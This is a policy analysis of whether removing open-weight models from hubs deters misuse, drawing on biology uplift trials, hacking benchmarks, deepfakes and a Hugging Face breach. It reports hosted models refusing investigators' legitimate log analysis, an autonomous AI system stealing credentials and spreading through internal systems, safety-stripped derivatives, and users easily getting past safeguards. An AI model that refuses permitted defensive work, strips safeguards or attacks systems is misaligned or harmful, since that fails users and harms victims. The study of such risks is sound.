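| Expected harmful events without friction | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Share that friction stops | 33% | 2% |
| Expected events averted | 0.033 | 0.002 |

If every event is equally bad, friction reduces expected harm by 17.5%, from 0.2 expected events to 0.165. Nearly all of that reduction comes from the unskilled group.

Now suppose that an event caused by a capable person is 100 times worse than one caused by an unskilled person. If the unskilled person's event counts as one unit of harm, the expected harm is 0.1 from the unskilled group and 10 from the capable group. Friction averts 0.033 + 0.2 = 0.233 of the total 10.1, or about 2.3%. It stops the same people as before, but most of the benefit now comes from the capable group, even though friction stops only 2% of them.

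The average chance within a group can also be misleading. Suppose 9,900 of the unskilled people are curious and would never hurt anyone, while the other 100 are determined and have a 1 in 1,000 chance each. The average is still 1 in 100,000. If friction stops 33% of the curious people but only 10% of the determined ones, about 33% of the group still gives up. But with equal harm per event, expected harm falls by only 6%, because most of the people who gave up were harmless.

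Nobody has good estimates of all these numbers for any kind of hazardous model, but there is some evidence about how much models help beginners.

### Beginners in a biology laboratory

The most direct evidence on biology comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly gave 77 of them access to large language models (LLMs) and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone.

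Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on techniques that researchers use to make a virus from its genetic sequence, practising on a virus commonly used in gene therapy. Everyone had safety training and a four-hour lesson on using LLMs, but nobody taught them the laboratory techniques. The LLMs came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off.

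The main test was whether people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with LLMs (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) did so. Chance could easily produce a difference this small.

The study found some signs of a smaller benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the LLM group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The share of people who reached each intermediate step was also higher in the LLM group for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. They ran this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

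The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the LLM group to finish, but so few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large benefit from these models, but not against a modest one.

The trial left out obstacles that an attacker would face. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they practised the techniques as separate tasks instead of carrying out one complete project. But an attacker could work for longer than eight weeks and might learn to use the models better. In the trial, 40% of the LLM group never showed a model a picture of their work.

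Five people finished without AI, so some beginners can evidently learn these techniques from websites and videos, at least when someone else provides the laboratory. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM. Losing access to a model would not have removed their most useful source of help.

### Beginners answering biology questions

Computer-based tests gave a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners eight sets of problems, from multiple-choice questions about viruses to long programming exercises. Those with LLMs were about 4.2 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9).

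Experts using the internet but no AI had also attempted four of the sets, and the beginners with LLMs beat them on three. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this does not mean the beginners knew more or could have done an expert's job.

The sample was small. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy did the written and multiple-choice problems, which made up six of the eight sets. They alternated between working with and without LLMs, so the researchers could compare each person's results with and without them. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds did the programming problems, each either with or without LLMs. Some participants had experience testing language models or writing prompts, which may have made them better at using LLMs than most beginners.

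Everyone knew whether they were allowed to use AI, and most of those doing the written problems received an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers. People without LLMs may therefore have tried less hard. This could explain some of the fourfold difference, but probably not all of it.

Almost 90% of participants also reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards. If a hosted model will answer the same questions, someone who can't find the weights loses very little. Hosted models may be less willing to answer now. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added protections to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help beginners develop biological weapons.

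### Why the results differ

The two studies measured different things. A person can copy a correct answer from an LLM without understanding it, but in a laboratory they also have to do the work and notice when something goes wrong. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach some of these skills better than text, which would explain why participants liked YouTube.

Time may matter too. A wrong answer on a test is final, but participants in the laboratory could retry each task as often as they liked for weeks, so those without AI could eventually find much of the missing knowledge online. An LLM would then save time without greatly increasing the number who finished. This fits the cell-growing task, in which people with LLMs succeeded about six days sooner.

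The models also made mistakes that beginners could not recognise, though an expert might have. In the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials. Participants with LLMs requested materials sooner than those without, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

Low statistical power explains only part of the gap between the two studies. Both are compatible with a modest benefit in the laboratory, but the trial's 95% confidence interval for the increase in completing the core tasks ends at about 2.6-fold, which excludes a fourfold increase. Success on biology questions is therefore a poor guide to how many beginners could do the laboratory work.

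Both studies used models from 2025, and models have improved a lot since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, and say that newer specialised tools already make fewer of the errors that held participants back. Better models could help more people finish the DNA task, but they may be less help to people who have trouble handling cells.

The models in these studies were also closed, so nobody could have downloaded them. Open-weight models have probably caught up by now. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the best open-weight model in June 2026 was four to seven months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks. The gap could be different in biology, but the laboratory trial would overstate what today's downloadable models can do only if that gap were much longer.

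### Hacking with GLM-5.3

In cyberattacks, the model can do much more of the work itself. In one of their tests of GLM-5.3, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic had models try to turn known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into complete working attacks. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, or 12%. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had judged too dangerous for general release, succeeded in 56, or 14%.

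A 12% success rate is more worrying than it sounds, because an attacker can run the model again. If each attempt had an independent 12% chance, ten attempts would produce at least one success about 72% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, since some flaws are much harder to exploit than others and the model may fail on those every time. Attacks on known flaws are also limited to people who haven't installed the fix.

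Other testers got very different scores on the same benchmark. According to Vonk, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) scored GLM-5.3 at 61.1% because it took the best of three attempts and gave credit for partial success. Baptista and Chen wrote for Reuters in August 2026 that the model's developer, Z.AI, reported 54.4%, compared with 78.0% for Anthropic's later Mythos 5. These scores are useful for comparing models tested in the same way, but they don't measure a criminal's chance of success.

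Longer attacks were harder for GLM-5.3. The security company Irregular tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. This was still the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

Two of Anthropic's other tests are more relevant to unskilled people because they recorded how much human effort the model needed. In one, GLM-5.3 worked on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of supervision from a researcher, and combined several previously unknown flaws it found into a working attack. In the other, a smaller version of the model built an attack from a known flaw with eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of a researcher's attention. The computing would have cost about $20 at Z.AI's prices.

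However, the supervisors were security researchers. Someone who knows which target to choose and when the model is going wrong may contribute more in twenty minutes than a beginner would in a week. These tests show that the model can save an expert a lot of time, but not whether a person with no expertise could get the same result.

Evidence about low-skilled attackers is much weaker. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), a consultant at the security firm GuidePoint said that people on Russian-language hacking forums were discussing how easily they could get round the safeguards of GLM-5.2, the previous version. This is evidence of interest, but people on such forums may already be skilled, and their discussions don't show that they attacked anyone with the model. Security firms also benefit commercially from drawing attention to new threats.

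The DDoS-for-hire market gives a better idea of what unskilled people do when a tool requires no skill. Its customers launched tens of thousands of attacks a week because someone else had set everything up. If a model could carry out other kinds of attack from a plain request, many more people might try them.

GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware, so most people who downloaded the weights would have to rent computers to run them. A beginner could more easily pay the developer, Z.AI, for online access, and removing copies of the weights from a hub would not affect that. Z.AI could refuse or ban that customer, but it can't cut off someone who runs the weights independently.

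### Sexual deepfakes

Ordinary users account for much more of the danger from sexual deepfakes, because the tools require little skill. The chance that a user causes harm could be one in ten or higher, rather than one in 100,000.

Suppose 10,000 ordinary users each have a one-in-ten chance of harming one person, and ten skilled makers each harm 100 people. Without friction, each group would harm 1,000 people, for a total of 2,000 victims. If friction again stops 33% of the ordinary users and 2% of the makers, there would be 330 + 20 = 350 fewer victims. This is a 17.5% reduction, the same proportion as in the first example, but here it means hundreds of people.

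The example assumes that the two groups do equal harm. But a small number of makers may cause far more harm, since many people on deepfake forums ask someone else to produce the image. Friction would then prevent a smaller share of the harm than the example suggests.

It is also uncertain how many images people would have made anyway with an older model or an app. Bengio and colleagues say the harm is well documented but systematic data on how common and severe it is remain limited. The number of users matters more here than for other hazards, but there is no reliable figure to put into the formula.

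### The three hazards compared

| | Sexual deepfakes | Cyberattacks | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled people looking for a model | Probably many | Unknown, but many people buy ready-made attacks | Presumably very few with harmful aims |
| Chance that each causes added harm | Probably high, but lower where older tools are good enough | Unknown, and probably rising as models do more of the work | Probably very low; no clear increase in laboratory success with 2025 models |
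| Harm from one success | Serious for one or more victims | From a brief interruption to widespread damage | Possibly catastrophic |
| Most useful effect of friction | Large numbers of ordinary users give up | Beginners fail to get a prepared model | One of the few determined people fails |

The same fall in downloads could prevent a lot of deepfake abuse but leave the biological danger unchanged, because nearly all the people who want a biology model could be students and researchers. For cyberattacks, the benefit would depend on whether the people deterred from downloading a model could have got it to work.

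### Do better models make unskilled people capable?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more people could now get the specialist knowledge needed to attempt biological misuse. Hong and colleagues are more cautious because much of the benefit disappeared when people had to work in a laboratory. The disagreement matters for takedowns because they affect unskilled people much more than capable ones.

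Uplift studies usually report how many times more likely people are to succeed with a model. Harm depends on the added chance:

added chance = chance without the model × (uplift − 1)

If an unskilled person has a 1 in a million chance of success and a model quadruples it, the model adds 3 in a million. If a capable person has a 1 in 100 chance and the model raises it by only 10%, the model adds 1 in 1,000, which is more than 300 times as much. A model can therefore help beginners far more in relative terms and still create most of its added danger by helping capable people.

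In the first example, the benefit of friction changes considerably if better models help one group more than the other. In the table, every event causes the same amount of harm.

| Change from the first example | Expected events without friction | Reduction from friction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 17.5% |
| Unskilled people become ten times as likely to cause harm | 1.1 | 30% |
| Capable people become ten times as likely to cause harm | 1.1 | 5% |

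Zhang and colleagues found that people from non-scientific fields outperformed experts on some tests, which supports the idea that models can replace skill. This idea is also more plausible for tasks where a computer can check the answer. For example, GLM-5.3 can test the attacks it writes, so it depends less on the user to notice mistakes.

There is also evidence that models work best for skilled people. Hong and colleagues found that participants who used LLMs more did not do better in the cell-growing task, and they suggest that beginners may not know what to ask or when an answer is wrong. A beginner may waste a week on the errors in a mostly correct answer that an expert could use.

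In the computer-based study, LLMs working alone often did better than beginners using them, which could support either view. The beginners were getting less from the models than they could have, but a model that can do the whole task alone might remove the disadvantage of being a beginner. This is already more realistic for hacking than for biology, where somebody still has to obtain materials and do physical work, unless machines can do that work too.

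Better models therefore seem likely to make more unskilled people dangerous in cyberattacks before they do so in biology. There is less room for such a change in sexual deepfakes.

If a model does make unskilled people capable, they are still unskilled while looking for it, which the objection doesn't account for. They may not know which file to choose or how to run it, even if the model could solve much harder problems for them afterwards. Friction that keeps them from getting started could therefore prevent serious harm.

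This advantage shrinks if they already have another AI model to help them. Choosing and installing software is an ordinary request, and a hosted model may have no reason to refuse it. In the example where unskilled people become ten times as likely to cause harm, suppose this help also cuts the share of them that friction stops from 33% to 10%. Friction then reduces expected harm by about 9% instead of 30%. It would still avert about 0.1 events, three times as many as in the first example, but about 1.0 would remain, compared with 0.165 in the first example.

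## Can friction delay a capable adversary, and what does it cost others?

A capable adversary, such as an extortion gang, needs to get the weights only once. It can then keep the file, remove the model's refusals without help and share copies privately with its partners. Even the largest open models are fairly easy to store. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion weights, which take up about 1.56 terabytes according to Thunder Compute, a company that rents out AI chips. They fit on a two-terabyte drive and would take about 35 hours to download over a 100-megabit connection.

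| What the group has to do | What a hub takedown changes |
|---|---|
| Learn that the model exists | Nothing, because the developer has announced it |
| Get a first copy | Delays a group that doesn't have one yet |
| Keep the copy | Nothing |
| Remove the refusals | Takes away ready-made versions, which the group can replace itself |
| Find hardware and run the model | Very little, though instructions on the model's page may disappear |
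| Share it with partners | Nothing, if they use private channels |

The objection holds for most of these steps. But new groups form and existing ones change their plans, so some will have no copy when a file disappears. They would have to find one elsewhere and decide whether to trust it. If the developer has published an identifier for the original file, a group can check that a stranger's copy matches. That check doesn't work for a derivative by an unknown maker, which might contain something malicious, but a capable group can make its own derivative from the original. A takedown might therefore delay such a group by a few days.

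### Acting before or after the first copies

In a hypothetical example, ten capable groups want a new model. Any group without a copy has a 20% chance of downloading one each week.

| When the model disappears | Groups still without a copy, on average | Chance that no group has one |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | 10 | 100% |
| After 1 week | 8 | 11% |
| After 4 weeks | 4.1 | 0.01% |
| After 12 weeks | 0.7 | Practically zero |

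If the groups share, one copy is enough for all of them, and a takedown after one week comes too late 89% of the time. If they are rivals who don't share, a takedown after four weeks still forces about four of them to look elsewhere.

Groups that follow AI closely would probably download an important model on its first day. Casper and colleagues put downloads of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at more than three million a month from Hugging Face alone. Automated systems probably account for many of these, but a takedown would still have to come very early to remove a model like that before it spread.

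Developers can act before anyone outside the company has a copy of the weights. Moonshot AI made Kimi K3 available online on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. In between, British and American government testers reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that the model performed significantly worse than the newest leading models. Eleven days is long enough for preliminary tests, but it would have left little time to fix a serious problem.

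Z.AI held back GLM-5.3 for longer. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), only selected security partners could use it in mid-August, in controlled environments. Tse and colleagues write that the company then widened access and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Derivatives with the safeguards removed were on Hugging Face by early October, so defenders had at most about seven weeks between the announcement and the public release.

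Other people start repackaging a model as soon as its weights are released. Atomic Chat's *How to Run GLM-5.3 Locally* offered compressed copies while some were still uploading and before llama.cpp, a popular program for running models at home, supported them. Home users therefore had a short wait, but a capable group could have run the original weights with the software Z.AI recommended.

UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says that acting late still has some value, because halting downloads can slow a model's spread and replacing a withdrawn model with a safer one can make the old version obsolete sooner. A safer replacement might attract ordinary developers, but an attacker would have no reason to switch if the old model did what they wanted.

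A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering harmful material from its training data. In research by AISI and two partners, this was, in the best case, ten or more times as effective against malicious retraining as defences added later. Casper and colleagues report good results for biological risks but consider it an open question whether filtering can work for hacking, where attack and defence draw on much the same knowledge. Filtering also can't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone supplies later. Removing knowledge after training looks even less promising. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, tested existing methods on harmless stand-in topics and found none that durably removed a capability while leaving related skills intact.

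### Hardware and expertise

Running a very large model costs far more than storing it. According to specifications a user collected on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page, Kimi K3 needs at least eight Nvidia B300 data-centre chips, each with 288 gigabytes of memory, or sixteen of the smaller B200s. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that Moonshot itself recommends 64 or more chips.

Tse and colleagues argue that misuse of the largest open models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running and retraining them takes computing power and technical expertise. Z.AI, which co-wrote their framework, publishes large open models and so has an interest in this argument, but the argument is still reasonable. The need for hardware also remains after thousands of people have copied the weights, by which point a takedown has lost most of its effect.

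However, people can get around the hardware barrier by renting chips or paying for access to a copy that someone else runs. Thunder Compute lists Kimi K3 at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text). A capable group could also sell access to a copy with its safeguards removed, much as DDoS-for-hire operators sell attacks, and the customers would need neither hardware nor skill.

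Another option is to accept a much slower model. Kimi K3 uses about 104 billion of its weights for each token, or roughly 52 gigabytes at four bits per weight. Featherless, which sells access to open models, estimates that ordinary server memory can supply about 576 gigabytes a second. The upper limit is therefore:

576 ÷ 52 ≈ 11 tokens a second

At that speed, a million tokens of output would take about 25 hours. The Hugging Face user cites a test in which Kimi K3 produced 370 tokens a second on data-centre chips, which would cut the time to 45 minutes. Featherless considers the slow method good enough for overnight jobs but not for an agent, a model that carries out a long task step by step. A patient attacker could use the slow method to look for flaws in a program, but probably not to move through a company's network before somebody noticed.

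People can also wait for smaller models to improve. An August 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched the best AI systems within a year or less. The largest model is also not necessarily the most dangerous. Kimi K3 did poorly on hacking compared with the newest closed models, and Epoch AI ranked GLM-5.3 as the strongest open model for hacking in October 2026.

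Hardware requirements limit how many people become capable adversaries more than they delay existing ones. A state agency can buy the chips, and a successful extortion gang can rent them. A talented programmer with little money may have to use a weaker model, wait for a better small model or find a sponsor.

### How a delay loses its value

A delay is useful only until the adversary can get another model that is just as good:

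useful delay = the delay from the restriction, or the time until an equivalent model is available, whichever is shorter

If removing a model delays a group by six months but another developer releases an equivalent model after two, the useful delay is two months. The removed model may also be obsolete by the fifth month.

Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones give a rough idea of how much time a developer can gain by never releasing a leading model's weights. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on hacking tasks, and Epoch AI has estimated the lag in both hacking and general ability.

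| Source | Date of estimate | Ability | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 for most of 2025 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

These figures don't show a steady trend, partly because the tests differ. AISI found the gap narrowing, but Epoch AI's later estimate is at the upper end of AISI's range. AISI also warned in July that it could not predict from its result whether open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made in April. GLM-5.3 has since come close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's test of attacks on Chrome, and its weights were public about six months after Mythos Preview appeared.

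Removing a model that is already open usually gains less time, because the delay lasts only until another open model is as good. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026 and was the best open model for hacking when AISI published its results in July. Even if every hub had refused to host it, anyone who wanted it could have had the stronger GLM-5.3 within about four months.

Falling costs also make a delay less valuable, because the next model may be cheaper as well as equally good. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model, performed about as well on AISI's short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released five months earlier. On tasks that both solved every time, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost $0.28, at the developers' advertised prices. DeepSeek was much weaker at long attacks, so the saving applies to only some of what an attacker would want to do.

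The value of a few months' delay depends on how people use the time. Someone who commits fraud every week causes less harm for as long as the delay lasts. A group planning one attack may carry it out later, unless defenders fix the flaw it planned to exploit or police catch the group first. Software companies can fix many flaws in a few months. Preparing for a new disease generally takes longer, though a delay could give companies that make DNA to order time to improve their checks on customers.

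Defenders also have to get their fixes to users. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. The developers had published the fixes but not yet released them in an update, so attackers could study the changes to find the flaws. If browser makers use a delay in attackers getting the model to close the gap between publishing fixes and releasing them, the benefit can last after attackers get it.

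Holding back one model gains a few months at most, but holding back every new model for two months would keep attackers about two months behind for as long as the policy lasted. Every developer near the frontier would have to cooperate. Moonshot AI, Z.AI and DeepSeek all released strong open models in 2026, and any one of them could cancel much of the benefit by releasing a model without the delay.

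### What the Hugging Face breach cost defenders

Restrictions can also slow the people trying to stop an attack, as Hugging Face discovered when an intruder broke into its systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that a malicious dataset ran code on one of its servers in July. An autonomous AI system then stole login credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend, leaving a log of more than 17,000 events.

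Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with leading hosted models, which meant sending them large numbers of real attack commands. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) reports that the company had tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which "refused a large part of that work". Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The company said that using AI let it finish in hours an analysis that would usually take days, and that neither the attack data nor the stolen credentials left its systems because it ran the model itself.

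This is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a capable model they can run themselves. It is weaker evidence against removing safety-stripped models, since Hugging Face used the original GLM-5.2. Banning capable open models would have removed that option, but removing a derivative advertised for cyberattacks would not have affected it. Hugging Face also has a commercial interest in open models, although it said the incident was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

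The attacker was not using an open model either, so taking down open weights would not have prevented that breach. Fortune quotes OpenAI's statement that a combination of its own models drove the incident, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one it had not yet released.

Defenders can keep copies of a model as easily as attackers can. Hugging Face advises companies to choose and test a model before they need it, and a company that does so will still have the model if a hub later removes it. But an unprepared company may need a model within hours, whereas an attacker can often spend weeks looking for one, so even a short delay could hurt the company more. A small company might also have to rent machines during an emergency and send stolen credentials to them.

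Better access to hosted models would solve part of this. In SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, Diana Kelley, head of security at Noma Security, said that no leading provider offered people investigating an attack a verified way around the safeguards. That seems too strong, since OpenAI had announced a pilot giving vetted users access in February. The security company PromptArmor writes that Anthropic also had a verification programme, but that it did not cover Fable 5 and security teams still reported blocked requests on the models it did cover. Anthropic also required the right to log and review conversations with Fable 5. Many companies could not accept that condition for data containing passwords or customer records, however helpful the model was.

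### Costs to researchers and oversight

Some safety researchers need the weights to examine or alter a model's internal workings. AISI uses open models for some of its work, and Proud and Fram needed them to test whether developers could remove dangerous knowledge. A takedown could also affect people who study safety-stripped models to find better defences.

Staged release can reduce this burden by giving approved researchers access first, but the developer would decide whom to approve and may have little reason to choose its harshest critics. Students and small laboratories might also find it difficult to apply for a file they could once download with one click. These burdens may be justified for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, but they are harder to justify for one that only repeats information already available elsewhere.

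Takedowns can also move activity to places where researchers can't see it. Tse and colleagues recommend monitoring publicly hosted derivatives, since a developer can't see what people do with downloaded weights. 10a Labs could measure the trade in safety-stripped models only because their makers had posted them openly on Hugging Face. If those makers moved to members-only archives, outsiders would know less about which models were spreading and who was making them.

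How much this loss matters depends on how people use the information. A public download count does not reveal who is planning an attack, and a capable adversary would probably avoid leaving useful traces on a hub. A hub can also keep a record of what it removes and share it with researchers. Leaving a dangerous file online to monitor it makes sense only if the monitoring leads to something useful, such as a warning to defenders or the identification of an uploader. But if removing a few fairly harmless models pushes a whole community into private channels, the loss of information could outweigh the benefit of removing them.

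Publicity is another risk. Visits to Kiwi Farms jumped when Cloudflare dropped it, and some Germans discovered pirate sites through news of a closure. If a model's removal is widely reported, curious people could learn that the model exists and that somebody considers it powerful. A capable group would probably know already, so the publicity mainly weakens deterrence of casual users. Hubs can limit it by not naming the files they remove, but outsiders then find it harder to check whether a removal was justified.

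### Disagreements over limiting distribution

Some writers think it is too late to limit dangerous capabilities at all. Uren (2026) says in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that governments can no longer confine AI's offensive hacking abilities to benign users. Uren reads a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as an admission of this. Open models have quickly followed closed ones, which supports this view. Axios also reported in August that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government, although an open-source agent can run on a closed model.

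Even if governments can't keep a capability from attackers permanently, they may still benefit from delaying access by a few months. The agencies were urging organisations to prepare, which takes time. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as a period in which defenders can use the best systems before others get similar abilities without the same safeguards.

The futility argument also becomes riskier when people apply it to one release after another. Each developer can say that a new model adds little danger because a slightly weaker one is already available. Tse and colleagues accept that a model adds little risk if it only repeats what is cheap and available elsewhere, but they warn that small increases can add up to a large one over several releases. They recommend that developers review the cumulative change as well as each model separately.

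AISI and Casper et al. make a more modest case for friction, and neither claims that it would stop a capable adversary. AISI's researchers say that even safeguards a user can trivially disable are useful against unsophisticated misuse. Casper et al. expect that someone with enough data and computing power can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make harmful changes laborious. They also note that a model can become much less accessible when a company stops providing it, even though existing copies still work.

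For that purpose, AISI considers withholding the weights of a high-risk model a strong defence. Tse and colleagues would suspend a release if tests showed that the model crossed certain limits, and would use staged or restricted access for less serious risks. They think developers should apply stricter limits to open models than to closed ones, because developers can't add controls to an open model after releasing it. Acting before release affects capable and unskilled people alike, but it deprives every legitimate user of the weights and does nothing about models that less cautious developers publish.

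The blogger Scott Alexander takes a different position in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on Astral Codex Ten in August 2026. Alexander expects governments to restrict open models after the first serious incident, and thinks campaigning for a ban before then would use up political support and probably fail. In the meantime, open models' lag of roughly six months would give some warning of what they could soon do. Alexander also values open models because they let people own their AI instead of depending on a few companies.

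This approach works best if small disasters come before large ones. That seems plausible for hacking, where attacks are common and some will fail or do limited damage. Alexander acknowledges that it is less certain for biological weapons, because attacks are so rare that AI could improve greatly between attempts. A ban after the first incident would also come too late for weights people had already downloaded, including those of the model that caused it.
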